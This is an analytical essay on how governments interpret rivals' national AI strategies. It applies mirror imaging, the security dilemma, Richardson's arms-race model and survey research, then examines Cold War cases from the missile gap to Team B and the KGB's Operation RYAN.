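# How States Read Rivals' AI Strategies: Mirror Imaging, Misperception and Arms Racing

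## How one state's plans can shape another's

A national AI strategy is a public document in which a government sets out its goals for artificial intelligence and how it plans to reach them, covering matters such as research funding, computing power, training, military uses and regulation. Dozens of governments have published one since 2016, and their rivals read them. In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aimed to make China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. As one reason for the plan, the State Council said that the major developed countries had come to treat AI as a matter of national competitiveness and security and were rushing to publish plans of their own. The Obama administration had published one nine months earlier. American officials soon began to cite China's 2030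 goal when they argued for more American effort.

It is hard to tell from the quotations whether one plan caused the next. A government may cite a rival's strategy because it fears or admires the rival, or because fear helps win money from a finance ministry that has refused the same request for years. A government also writes its strategy for its own public, its agencies, its allies and its rivals at once, so a sentence meant to get a provincial official to spend may alarm a general abroad. Scholars of international politics have worked on problems like these since the early Cold War, mostly with missiles in mind, and most of their tools also apply to AI strategies.

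### Mirror imaging

Richards Heuer, a long-serving CIA officer, gave intelligence analysts their standard warning about mirror imaging in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). He described it as filling a gap in knowledge of the other side by assuming that it will act as one's own side would in the same position. In the chapter "Keeping an Open Mind", he argued that major intelligence failures usually happen because analysts discount or misread relevant information they already have.

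American analysts failed to predict India's nuclear tests of May 1998, even though the party that had just won the Indian election had promised in its manifesto to make the country a nuclear power. Admiral David Jeremiah, who reviewed the failure, blamed an "everybody-thinks-like-us" mind-set. The United States would not have thought the tests worth the sanctions, so its analysts assumed that India would not either, and they did not believe the manifesto.

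Ken Booth, a British scholar of strategy, criticized Western strategists more broadly in his 1979 book *Strategy and Ethnocentrism*. Ethnocentrism is the habit of seeing other societies in terms of one's own and, often, ranking them lower. Booth argued that Western strategists had built their theories around an abstract rational actor who reasoned much as they did, and had then expected Moscow to reason the same way.

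Mirror imaging made analysts expect too little in the Indian case, but it can as easily make them expect too much, because the direction of the error depends on what their own side is like. An official from a country where national plans are mostly aspiration will tend to dismiss a foreign plan as talk, even if the foreign country's local governments will lose money or promotions for missing the plan's targets. An official used to plans that carry budgets and deadlines may mistake a wish for a funded programme. The Pentagon's practice of net assessment, a long-term comparison of two sides that includes how each side judges the balance, developed partly to guard against such mistakes.

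The older phrase "mirror image" has a different meaning from "mirror imaging". *Perceiving a Competitor* (Abbe, 2026), a monograph for the US Army War College, recounts how the psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner visited the Soviet Union and found that the Russians' distorted picture of Americans was "curiously similar to our view of them". In 1961 he called this a mirror image. Here each side thinks the other wicked, whereas Heuer's analyst thinks the other side is like his own. A government can do both at once, by assuming that its rival wants the dominance it would want for itself and condemning the rival for wanting it.

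Assuming that foreigners think differently can also mislead. Abbe describes a study by Daniel Ames and colleagues in which American adults considered a military stand-off in the South China Sea. They preferred de-escalation but generally expected Chinese citizens to prefer escalation. Participants who felt similar to Chinese people attributed their own preferences to them, while those who felt little similarity relied on a stereotype of Chinese people as competitive and bent on dominance. In another study Abbe reviews, British and American students overestimated how collectivist Chinese students were, and American adults guessed more accurately after being prompted to think about what they had in common with a Chinese student. Projecting one's own thinking onto a rival is sometimes more accurate than the alternative, so mirror imaging is a risk to check in each case but does not by itself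 prove that a judgement is wrong.

### The security dilemma and two models of an adversary

Misreading a rival matters more because governments usually feel that they cannot wait and see. Suppose that neither of two states wants to attack the other, but neither can be certain of the other's intentions, and no higher authority will rescue a state that guesses wrong. If one arms as a precaution, the other sees new weapons, cannot tell whether they are meant for defense or attack, and arms too. Both end up poorer and less safe. John Herz, a German-born American scholar, named this the security dilemma in 1950.

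In *Racing toward Tragedy?* (2014), a study of military competition in Asia, Liff and Ikenberry use "security dilemma" more narrowly than people usually do, only for cases in which both sides are content with the status quo and would rather not compete. They found some competition of that kind in the region, but several other cases arose wholly or mainly from a real conflict of interest, in which one side believed the other wanted to change the status quo. The two kinds of rivalry can look the same from outside, since in both each side arms and cites the other as the reason. They need different remedies, because reassurance can calm a frightened state but does little to settle a dispute over who owns an island.

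Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is worst when states cannot tell offensive preparations from defensive ones and the attacker has the advantage. Offensive and defensive uses of AI are hard to tell apart. A data centre that trains a model to translate speech can also train one to pick targets, and foreign readers learn little from a promise of "AI leadership" about which use the government intends. Liff and Ikenberry argue that government rhetoric can create or worsen a spiral, because other states judge intentions by it. A published strategy is a form of rhetoric that a government has considered with unusual care.

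Brown's *An Exploration of the Nascent AI Race Dynamics*, an article in a student journal, used American and Chinese speeches, policies and think-tank reports to test whether the two countries' competition over AI was a security dilemma. The test had four conditions: both states seek security, they gather power as a defence against uncertainty, there is an identifiable cycle of action and reaction, and the balance between offence and defence also points to a security dilemma. Brown found that the competition was not yet a security dilemma but thought that one might still emerge. The finding dates from the years when both countries' first plans were new, but the conditions are still useful.

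Jervis's 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* contrasts two models of how an adversary responds to pressure. In the deterrence model, the adversary is an aggressor who probes for weakness. He learns from concessions that making demands works, so the right policy is strength and a visible willingness to use it. The usual example is the 1930s, when Britain and France gave way to Hitler. In the spiral model, the adversary is afraid. Threats confirm his fears, so he arms, and the state that threatened him takes this as proof of the hostility it had suspected. The right policy is therefore restraint and reassurance. The usual example is the lead-up to war in 1914.

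A government that picks the wrong model makes its own position worse, because reassurance leads an aggressor to ask for more and threats lead a frightened state to arm. Jervis argues that hawks and doves disagree mostly about the particular adversary's intentions, and less about how states behave in general. The evidence seldom settles that disagreement, because a build-up can be expected from either kind of state. For example, someone using the deterrence model will see China's 2030 target as a bid for supremacy, while someone using the spiral model will see it as a response to the foreign plans that the State Council had mentioned.

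Glaser (2024), in *Fear Factor*, puts the same choice in terms of greedy and insecure states. The standard prescription is to deter a greedy state, but for an insecure one "the solution is not so simple". Brian Rathbun, Caleb Pomeroy and Joshua Kertzer, in *Shooting from the Hip*, found that people favour retaliation and the deterrence model when they rely on intuition, and lean towards diplomacy when they think carefully. Their four studies included a time-pressure experiment and an analysis of texts by American Cold War officials. An official who skims a summary of a foreign plan on the way to a meeting may therefore lean towards deterrence.

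### Seeing one's own reflection

A rival's plan is also harder to interpret when it is a response to one's own. For example, State A announces that it will lead the world in AI, and State B responds with a target of its own. A then reads B's target as a sign of independent ambition and raises its budget, although the target was partly a response to A's announcement. This is reflexive threat assessment, the judging of a threat from statements and plans that are partly a response to one's own. A may be right that B's programme is large and real but wrong about its cause. The mistake matters because A will ask what B intends to do but never what B would have done if A had made no announcement.

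Reflexive control, a Soviet idea with a similar name, is deliberate. Vladimir Lefebvre, a Soviet mathematical psychologist, developed it in the 1960s, and Soviet military writers took it up. One side feeds its opponent selected information so that the opponent, reasoning freely from it, reaches the decision the first side wants. For example, a government might advertise an expensive AI project in the hope that a rival would waste money copying it. Reflexive assessment can occur without manipulation, even between honest governments that read each other carefully. To show reflexive control, a historian needs evidence of intent, such as an order or a planning paper. Evidence that a rival wasted money in response is not enough.

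### Richardson's equation

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist and Quaker better known for his work on weather forecasting, put the idea of action and reaction into mathematics between the world wars. In his model each state's rate of arming depends on what the other has, on what its own arms cost and on how it feels about the other for reasons unconnected with arms. For two identical states, with one factor added to allow for misperception, the equation is

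dx/dt = k·a·y − m·x + g

Here x is the state's own level of effort, y is the rival's, and dx/dt is how fast x is changing. The coefficient a is how much new effort each unit of the rival's effort prompts. The coefficient m is the burden of existing effort, and m·x has a minus sign because taxpayers and competing ministries resist increases more strongly the more a state already spends. The constant g covers reasons to arm even against a rival with nothing, such as old grievances, ambition or an industry lobby. The added factor k is the ratio of what the state thinks the rival has to what the rival actually has. The state sees correctly when k is 1, sees 40 per cent more than there is when k is 1.4, and underestimates when k is below 1.

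Effort stops changing when dx/dt is zero. Since the states are identical, x then equals y, and a line of algebra gives the level at which they settle:

x = g / (m − k·a)

With a = 0.5, m = 0.8 and g = 1, the denominator is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 if both states see correctly, and each settles at about 3.3. If both exaggerate by 40 per cent, the denominator falls to 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1 and each settles at 10, three times as high. If both exaggerate by 70 per cent, k·a is 0.85, which is larger than m, so each round of reaction outweighs the burden and effort grows without limit. Effort settles only if k is below 1.6, the value at which k·a equals m.

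Starting from zero effort on both sides, the three cases run as follows.

| Exaggeration (k) | After 1 period | After 10 | After 40 | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.9 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 1.4 | 1.0 | 6.3 | 9.8 | 10 |
| 1.7 | 1.0 | 13.0 | 127.8 | no level |

After one period the three races are almost impossible to tell apart. An official one or two years into a competition could not have told from the size of the budgets whether the competition would level off.

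If one state exaggerates by 70 per cent and the other sees correctly, the race does settle, with the first state's effort at about 7.7 and the second's at about 6.0. The second state's effort is nearly twice what it would be against a rival that also saw correctly, because it is responding to the first state's mistake. It therefore has reason to care how well others read its plans. Underestimation lowers effort, which settles at 2 when k is 0.6 on both sides, although the equation does not show whether a state would be safe at that level.

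Richardson thought his equations described what people would do if they did not stop to think, which explains much of what the model leaves out. Its states do not plan ahead, bargain or try to deceive. The factor k stays fixed, whereas real intelligence services learn, and a satellite photograph can correct an exaggerated estimate overnight. The model has no third parties, and its only limit on what an economy can bear is the steady restraint of m. It also omits motive, so a greedy state and a frightened one with the same coefficients behave alike, and the model cannot be used to choose between Jervis's two models.

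Richardson's model leaves out two things that matter particularly for AI, a rival's plans and a finishing line. Its states react to what a rival already has, but a state reading a rival's strategy reacts to what the rival hopes to have in ten years, which is much easier to exaggerate. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, describes a model by Stafford and colleagues that adds features of a patent race to the security dilemma, such as uncertainty and an advantage for whoever finishes first. That model may suit AI better than a comparison of stockpiles. Hatz notes that scholars tend to avoid calling AI competition as a whole an arms race, mainly because AI has uses across the whole economy and is not a particular weapon, though they accept the phrase for its military uses.

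### Experiments in China and the United States

The spiral model assumes that people see their own side's measures as defensive and the same measures by a rival as threatening. Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek tested this assumption in *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (2024), using parallel survey experiments on the public in China and the United States in 2016. The experiments used two conflict scenarios, one in the South China Sea and the other around Hawaii. Respondents judged the motives behind each side's actions and said how their own country should respond. To test whether empathy helps, the researchers had some respondents consider the other side's view first.

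Both Chinese and American respondents attributed their own country's actions to defensive motives and the other's to offensive ones. The effect was stronger in China, where respondents viewed American intentions far more negatively than Americans viewed Chinese ones.

Taking the other side's perspective had opposite effects on American and Chinese respondents. Americans who did so became more willing to answer a de-escalation with one of their own. Chinese respondents who did so became more inclined to escalate when the other side stepped back, because they took the step back as a sign of weakness. People imagine a rival's view using what they already believe about that rival, and Abbe's explanation is that the exercise strengthened the Chinese respondents' existing belief that American actions signal resolve and not trust.

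An experiment on a different subject supports this explanation. In *Effort versus accuracy* (Landau-Wells 2024), half of a sample of 839 Americans rated why climate change or illegal immigration seemed dangerous to them, on nine kinds of possible harm. The other half guessed how people worried about the issue would answer. Those who shared the worry guessed better than chance. Those who did not share it made guesses that fell within the range of real answers less often than random responses would have, though their wrong guesses were closer to that range than random ones. They were making an effort but misunderstood the worry. Asking them to think about the worried people's emotions first made no significant difference. This suggests that an official who does not think American limits on chip exports endanger China will be a poor judge of why Chinese officials think so, however hard that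 official tries.

The American result from 2016 may be out of date, and Americans may now respond more as the Chinese respondents did. Abbe notes that the share of Americans who call China an enemy peaked at 42 per cent in 2024, and that in 2026, after some recovery, 71 per cent still viewed the country unfavourably. In *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, Bell and Quek (2025) ran parallel experiments in both countries in early 2020 and mid-2023. They reminded respondents of four things that theorists expect to ease a security dilemma: the difference between offensive and defensive forces, economic interdependence, nuclear weapons, and the fact that the dilemma works on both sides. None of these easily reduced the sense of threat, so explaining the theory to people does not seem to make them feel much less threatened.

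The survey experiments tested ordinary people rather than the officials who write AI strategies, but other work by Kertzer suggests that officials probably start with the same bias. In a meta-analysis of 162 paired treatments, each given to political elites and to the public, he found that political scientists had exaggerated the gap between the two. In separate experiments, he and other colleagues found that groups were just as prone as individuals to the biases that favour hawkish choices. But a ministry reads a foreign plan over months, with translators and a budget to defend, and no survey reproduces that setting. The experiments therefore cannot show how much of the bias remains by the time a programme is funded.

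### Three outcomes and what else could explain them

Reading a rival's plan can lead to three results, which often occur together but need not. *Convergence* means that the states' programmes become more alike in aims, organisation or technology. One cause is emulation, the deliberate copying of a rival. *Misperception* means overestimating or underestimating what the rival has or wants. In a *spiral*, each side increases its effort in response to the other's last increase. Two states can converge while judging each other accurately. They can misjudge each other without racing, if each underestimates the other. They can also race without misperception, if each really does want what the other has.

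Rival states' budgets can rise together for reasons other than an arms spiral. The oldest alternative explanation is domestic politics, on which ministries, armed services and firms want the money anyway and use the foreign plan as their best argument for it. Career incentives may push in the same direction. *Under Pressure* (Cerny and Truex 2024), a study of American foreign policy professionals, combined more than fifty interviews with a survey experiment on nearly five hundred people. It found diverse opinions on China, but many participants complained of "hawkflation" or groupthink, and about a quarter of survey respondents reported instances of professional pressure. If analysts write more hawkishly than they privately think, a strategy that quotes a rival's plan may be a poor guide to what its writers believed about that plan. *The Elusive Consensus* (Lin and Ralston 2026) also questions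 the common belief that Americans agree about the threat from China.

The other main explanation for similar plans is that states are responding to the same publicly available technology. Researchers published deep learning methods openly, and governments everywhere could watch a Google program beat one of the world's best Go players in March 2016. If two states adopt similar plans soon after such an event, they may be reacting almost entirely to the event rather than to each other.

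Richardson's equation shows how hard it is to separate these explanations from totals alone. In the worked example, two states that reacted to each other and saw each other correctly settled at about 3.3. If a is zero, so that neither state reacts to the other, and g rises from 1 to 2.67, they settle at the same level. Domestic lobbies and a breakthrough that both states can see act through g, while the rival's effort acts through a, so different causes can produce identical budgets. Telling them apart requires evidence about whether a change came before or after the foreign plan reached the responsible officials, whether those officials had already asked for the same thing, and whether states with no such rival made the same change.

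### Five questions for each case

The cases range from Cold War missile estimates to the American and Chinese AI plans of 2025 and 2026. The same five questions apply to each case so that they can be compared.

1. *What did the government publish?* A plan, a budget and a speech commit a government to different degrees, and some of the most influential evidence in the older cases was secret.
2. *Who read it, and in what translation?* A Chinese phrase for a goal can become a threat in English, and few senior officials on either side read the other's language. Many will have known only a summary or a press report.
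3. *What did they conclude?* Private assessments count for more than public statements here, because officials who want money have a reason to sound alarmed.
4. *What programme or budget changed?* Alarm that moved no money and created no office is weak evidence of a spiral.
5. *What later turned out to be true, and what else could explain the change?* This question covers both the accuracy of the reading and the rival explanations.

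The fifth question is the hardest to answer for recent cases. Historians can check American estimates of Soviet missiles against records from both sides, but they had to wait decades to do so. Nobody can yet do the same for a strategy that a government published last year, so anyone judging whether readers interpreted it correctly has to rely on budgets, procurement notices and what officials have since let slip.

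## American and Soviet estimates of each other, 1957 to 1983

### The missile gap

The missile gap was the belief, common in the United States between 1957 and 1961, that the Soviet Union was far ahead in building intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could carry nuclear warheads from one superpower to the other. The belief was wrong, and the CIA has declassified enough of the papers behind it for historians to trace the error almost year by year. Most of these papers are National Intelligence Estimates, secret documents that give the agreed view of the CIA, the State Department and the armed services' intelligence staffs on a foreign question. Agencies that disagree record their objections in footnotes.

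American alarm began on 26 August 1957, when the Soviet news agency TASS reported a successful ICBM test. Within ten weeks the Soviet Union had put the first two artificial satellites into orbit. American estimators had expected the first Soviet ICBMs in 1960 or 1961. According to the CIA's *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles*, they brought the date forward to between mid-1958 and mid-1959. The CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), a special estimate from December of that year, projected up to ten missiles in that period, 100 about a year later, and 500 within two or at most three years of the first ten. The estimators had detected four launches from the new test range in Kazakhstan, two of them carrying the satellites. The Joint Staff's intelligence deputy objected in a footnote that the missile's own test programme had not yet begun.

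*Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, the U.S. intelligence community's estimate of August 1958, kept the figures of 100 and 500 missiles but moved the dates later, to 1960 and to 1961 or 1962. The estimators admitted that they had no direct evidence of preparations to produce or deploy the missile. In a footnote, they added that the numbers were "selected arbitrarily" to show how fast the Soviet Union could build, not how many missiles it probably wanted. Congress and the newspapers soon learned the general drift of the estimates, and mistook what the Soviet Union could do for a prediction of what it would do.

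The journalist Fred Kaplan, in an account reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, traces the number 500 to an earlier scare. In July 1955 American air attachés in Moscow counted 28 Bison bombers in a fly-past, and the Air Force assumed that about twice as many existed. (Some analysts later suspected that the same aircraft had flown past twice, but nobody has confirmed it.) American targeting studies suggested that an attack on the United States would take about 500 bombers, so Air Force Intelligence expected the Soviet Union to build about that many. CIA economists then studied photographs of the bombers' tail numbers and worked out that the factory was producing them in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed. When the bomber forecast collapsed in late 1957, Air Force Intelligence, in Kaplan's account, kept the number 500 and applied it to ICBMs instead.

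The analysts had assumed an aim, calculated the forces it required, and forecast that the Soviet Union would build them. The foreword to the U.S. intelligence community's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (1959), approved in February 1960, acknowledges that they based their judgement partly on how many missiles Soviet planners would need against American bomber bases and missile sites. An American officer would have planned the Soviet force in much this way. But The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* describes a Soviet military that feared another invasion from Europe like the German one of 1941. The Ground Forces controlled the missiles until 1960 and had little interest in targets across an ocean, and the military spent more on air defence than on strategic attack until the early 1960s.

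The forecasts weakened little despite a lack of evidence that missiles were being deployed. In a 1968 review for the CIA, filed with the agency's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970), Howard Stoertz explained that American collectors could not watch most of the territory where missiles might stand. Estimators therefore refused to treat the absence of evidence of deployment as evidence that there was none. Edward Proctor and Roland Inlow, also at the CIA, were uneasy about this. They compared the Soviet programme with American practice, which in this case pointed them in the right direction. From what American contractors told them about building missile sites in the United States, they estimated that a 500-missile programme would need up to 500,000 construction workers, and they could find no trace of such an effort.

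Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, made the error worse. In February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had organized mass production of ICBMs, and CIA analysts accepted the claim as fact in a paper that June. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, analysts also read his cuts to the army as clearing the way for an all-out missile drive. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence colonel who spied for the CIA and the British, told his handlers that Khrushchev wanted to give the impression of a huge missile programme when practically none existed.

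The Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, projected the most Soviet ICBM launchers, and the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, projected the fewest. The table compares their projections with the number that American analysts later established.

| Estimate | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| February 1960, majority | 140–200 | 350–450 |
| February 1960, Air Force | 185 | 640 |
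| August 1960, Army and Navy | about 50 | 200 |
| August 1960, Air Force | about 200 | 700 |
| June 1961, majority | 50–100 | 150–300 |
| June 1961, Air Force | at least 120 | 550 |
| September 1961, majority | 10–25 (in September) | 75–125 |
| Later count | 4 | 91 |

British analysts worked from much the same raw intelligence as the Americans but estimated Soviet ICBMs more accurately, apparently because they started from different assumptions. They were not good at missile estimates in general, since their estimates of shorter-range missiles were poor for most of the period.

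Satellite photographs settled the dispute over how many ICBMs the Soviet Union had. A CORONA satellite returned its first usable film in August 1960, which covered more of the Soviet Union than all the U-2 spy plane flights combined. By the summer of 1961 analysts could rule out many of the suspected launch sites. That September, in the U.S. intelligence community's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), they counted 10 to 25 launchers and correctly forecast 75 to 125 for mid-1963. The Air Force still insisted that there had been about 50 in mid-1961. The analysts now judged that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their first ICBMs, which were too cumbersome to use in large numbers, and to wait for a better missile. The U.S. intelligence community's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963) reported that deployment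 of the first type had stopped at four launchers. But the Soviet Union had built shorter-range missiles vigorously, with 250 to 300 launchers, most of them within reach of Europe.

The majority forecast of February 1960 for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times the number later counted. The exaggeration factors in the worked example of Richardson's equation were only 1.4 and 1.7. But the error lasted only about four years, because the Americans had a reason to check and eventually had a camera in orbit to do it with.

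According to Bird and Bird, the Soviet successes of 1957 led the United States to start or speed up funding for about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. John Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, and after taking office he sped up the Polaris submarine missile and the Minuteman ICBM. The American force kept growing for years after the correction of September 1961. It levelled off at 1,054 ICBMs and 656 submarine missiles, according to Balzer (2024) in *Knowing Your Enemy*. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, justified the continued growth as a hedge against a later Soviet build-up. Desmond Ball, an Australian scholar of strategy, argued in *Politics and Force Levels* (1980) that the size of the force also owed much to bargaining between the White House, the armed services and Congress. McNamara said in 1967 that with better information the country would not have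 needed so large an arsenal.

The missile gap was plainly a misperception, and it helped drive the American half of a possible arms spiral. American leaders spent more because of Soviet missiles that did not exist, although a domestic lobby already wanted those weapons and helped keep the programme going after the mistake was discovered. Soviet leaders then faced a real American lead, and they knew that the Americans could now find their few unprotected launchers. They began a large build-up of their own in the 1960s, but it is harder to establish whether they did so because of the American force.

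### Wohlstetter and the missiles nobody forecast

By the late 1960s many Americans had concluded from the missile gap that the United States exaggerated Soviet strength, armed in response, and so forced Moscow to arm. McNamara gave this view its best-known form in September 1967, when he described an "action-reaction phenomenon" driving the arms race. He hoped that American restraint would encourage Soviet restraint. In a 1965 interview he had said that the Soviet leaders had decided they had lost the race in numbers and were no longer competing.

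McNamara was mistaken about that. The Soviet Union had 1,527 ICBM launchers in October 1972, according to an American estimate reproduced on The Black Vault, a website that collects declassified documents, and 1,572 ICBMs by 1975, according to Balzer. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* concedes that estimators in the 1960s failed to recognize how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or overtake the American missile force. McNamara thought it irrational to pay for nuclear superiority when either side could destroy the other anyway, and he expected Moscow to agree. This mirror imaging led him to underestimate the Soviet buildup. The same habit had led the analysts who predicted a missile gap to overestimate it.

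In 1974 Albert Wohlstetter attacked the accepted lesson in two *Foreign Policy* articles, "Is There a Strategic Arms Race?" and "Rivals, But No 'Race'". Wohlstetter was a strategist at the University of Chicago who had made his name at the RAND Corporation, a think tank working mainly for the Air Force. He took 51 forecasts of Soviet ICBMs, submarine missiles and bombers that American defence secretaries had given Congress since the early 1960s, and compared each with what the Soviet Union had deployed by the date in question. Most forecasts had a low and a high figure. The low figure never exceeded the number deployed, and the midpoint exceeded it twice. The high figure exceeded it nine times, so the Soviet Union had usually built more than the highest number the Americans forecast.

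Wohlstetter also looked at the American side. If each country were responding to the other's increases with its own, American spending on strategic forces should have risen. He found that, after adjusting for inflation, it had fallen well below its level of the late 1950s, and that the total explosive power of the American arsenal had fallen too. He concluded that the two countries were rivals whose programmes followed different courses, and that "race" was a poor word for their competition when one side was cutting back.

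Critics replied that he had chosen a convenient period, since his comparison began just after the largest overestimate of the Cold War. He also counted launchers and aircraft but not warheads or their quality. An essay in The New York Review of Books argued that the Soviet threat had seldom turned out greater than the official worst case and that pessimists in Washington habitually treated the worst case as the probable one. By the time of this dispute, the forecasts were becoming overestimates again. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, recounts in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) that once the Soviet Union began putting several warheads on each missile, some American projections gave it as many as 14,000 ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s. By then it had fewer than half that number.

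Both sides in this argument had good evidence from the years they cited. American estimates were far too high around 1960, too low for most of the 1960s, and too high again for warheads in the 1970s. Because the errors changed direction, an official could not have corrected the estimates by always adding or always subtracting a fixed amount.

Wohlstetter's case against the action-reaction account has outlasted his statistics. Harold Brown, defence secretary under President Carter, told Congress in 1979 that "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build". Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne (2021), in *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*, used Brown's line and interviews with former officials to argue that American programmes had never been the lead cause of an arms race. They accept that the two countries influenced each other, but they found virtually no evidence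 that American restraint had produced restraint in return, and they think it arrogant to assume that Moscow took its cues from Washington. They wrote in support of modernizing the American arsenal. Their conclusion about restraint is too sweeping, since in 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced the withdrawal of most short-range nuclear weapons and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps within days.

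Delay makes it hard to tell whether one side's build-up was a response to the other's. A missile force takes most of a decade to design, test and install. Soviet launchers that appeared in 1969, after the American force had stopped growing, may have been a response to the American build-up of 1961, or the result of a Soviet decision to seek superiority whatever the Americans did. The totals cannot show which, because the Soviet total would rise while the American total stood still in either case. Evidence from inside the Soviet system partly supports the second explanation. Balzer cites a senior Russian official who blamed "a kind of internal arms race" within the defence industry, where rival design bureaux competed to sell their missiles. James Schlesinger, who as defence secretary in 1973 set up the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment under Andrew Marshall, had argued in the 1960s that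 responses to a rival were slow and depended heavily on the habits of the organizations making them.

The British-American strategist Colin Gray took a middle position in *Understanding the Arms Race* (1982). He agreed with Wohlstetter that the term "arms race" misled as much as it informed, but thought the public's use of it broadly reasonable, because each country had named the other as its main adversary and watched the other's programmes almost desperately. His view seems fair. The American underestimates of the 1960s show misperception, but the launcher totals do not by themselves show a spiral. The United States stopped adding launchers while the Soviet Union continued, and the evidence suggests that Soviet politics explain the Soviet buildup at least as much as American weapons do.

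### Team B

Wohlstetter's articles encouraged people in Washington who thought that the CIA was underrating Moscow. In 1976 the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, agreed to an experiment in which outside experts would examine the evidence behind the annual estimate of Soviet strategic forces and see whether it supported a gloomier view. Three panels studied Soviet air defences, missile accuracy and strategic objectives. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the panel on objectives, whose members included Paul Nitze, a veteran arms negotiator. "Team B" usually refers to this panel's report.

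Team B's main charge was mirror imaging, which its report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), called "perhaps the single gravest cause" of American misunderstanding. The panel argued that CIA analysts relied on satellite photographs and other technical data, then inferred Soviet motives from American ideas. Because Americans regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide, it said, the analysts assumed that Soviet leaders wanted missiles only to deter an attack. Americans separated war from peace and offence from defence, whereas Soviet doctrine, in the panel's reading, treated each pair as parts of one strategy. The panel also thought that the analysts underplayed the threat because they knew what was at stake in the arms control talks of the time.

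Pipes and his colleagues wanted more attention paid to "soft" evidence, meaning what Soviet leaders and military writers said about their aims. They read the official goal of "the worldwide triumph of socialism" as a working plan for Soviet world domination rather than rhetoric. They concluded that Soviet leaders believed a nuclear war could be fought and won, sought superiority in every branch of arms, and might pose a threat that would peak in about 1980 to 1983.

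The charge was partly right. McNamara had expected Soviet leaders to reason as he did, and they had not. After the Cold War the BDM Corporation, an American defence contractor, interviewed former Soviet officials for the Pentagon. One of them, General Andrian Danilevich, who had worked on Soviet nuclear war plans, confirmed that the leadership had striven for superiority. He also described an exercise in 1972 in which Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, was to press a button launching three missiles with dummy warheads. Brezhnev was visibly shaken and asked his defence minister more than once whether it was really only an exercise. Soviet officers did plan to fight a nuclear war, as their doctrine required, but the reaction of Brezhnev, who would have had to order it, does not fit easily with the panel's picture of leaders who thought they could win one.

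The panel's forecasts were poor. Anne Hessing Cahn, a former arms control official, examined them in *Killing Detente* (1998). The panel thought the Soviet Backfire bomber could reach the United States and expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 of them by early 1984, but it had about 235. The panel found no sign that the Soviet navy had a new way of detecting submarines without listening for them, and suggested that the lack of evidence might mean the system was already in service. By 1983 the CIA had concluded that the growth of Soviet military spending had slowed to about 2 per cent a year from the mid-1970s, about when the panel warned of an intense build-up. Podvig found from Soviet records that the missiles thought to threaten the American ICBM force were less accurate than American analysts had believed, and that the Soviet Union did not have the ability to threaten that force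 in the 1970s. Raymond Garthoff, a former CIA analyst and diplomat, reviewed the declassified record in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* and judged that virtually all of the panel's criticisms of the official estimates had been wrong.

The CIA's own analysts were not much better in the following years. A 1989 agency review found that its estimates since the mid-1970s had consistently exaggerated how fast the Soviet Union would modernize its strategic forces. Team B's influence may explain some of the exaggeration, since the estimate the agency finished in late 1976 was already gloomier than earlier ones.

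Team B's members were right that Soviet leaders differed from American ones, but they assumed without grounds that the difference made Soviet leaders more dangerous, and they had no test that could have proved them wrong. When they found no evidence of a weapon, they could treat its absence as proof of secrecy, much as the missile gap estimators had done. Several members went on to found or join the Committee on the Present Danger, which campaigned for higher defence spending, and some later served under Ronald Reagan. American military spending rose steeply after 1979, but the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the hostage crisis in Iran came at about the same time, so the share of the increase attributable to Team B is small and uncertain. The episode is good evidence of misperception, in a more alarmed form than before, but weak evidence of a spiral.

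### Operation RYAN

Soviet leaders also tried to assess American plans, and the system they built to do so from 1981 was as flawed as any in Washington. In May of that year Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a conference of its officers that the United States was preparing for nuclear war. He ordered them to work with military intelligence on a worldwide effort to detect the preparations, called RYAN after the Russian words for nuclear missile attack. Western historians know about it mainly from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British, and from East German secret police files that became available after 1989.

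Gordievsky and the historian Christopher Andrew published some of Moscow's instructions to the KGB's London station. In February 1983 Moscow ordered its officers there to count the windows lit at night in government buildings and the cars parked outside. They were to monitor blood donor centres, including the price paid for blood, because a government expecting casualties would stock up. They were also to look for unusual contacts between the government and senior churchmen or bankers, whom Moscow expected the authorities to warn in advance. But British blood donors are unpaid, and lit windows could mean that civil servants were working late on a budget. By late 1984 the list of indicators that the KGB shared with its East German ally had 292 entries, covering politics, the armed forces, intelligence services, civil defence and the economy.

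KGB officers abroad made a Western nuclear attack look more likely even when they doubted it would happen. According to Gordievsky, his colleagues in London thought the idea far-fetched but reported the signs they had been told to look for, because reporting nothing would have made them look idle. Moscow then took the reports as confirmation and asked for more. Cerny and Truex found that American specialists on China felt professional pressure to reach hawkish conclusions, but that pressure is mild by comparison.

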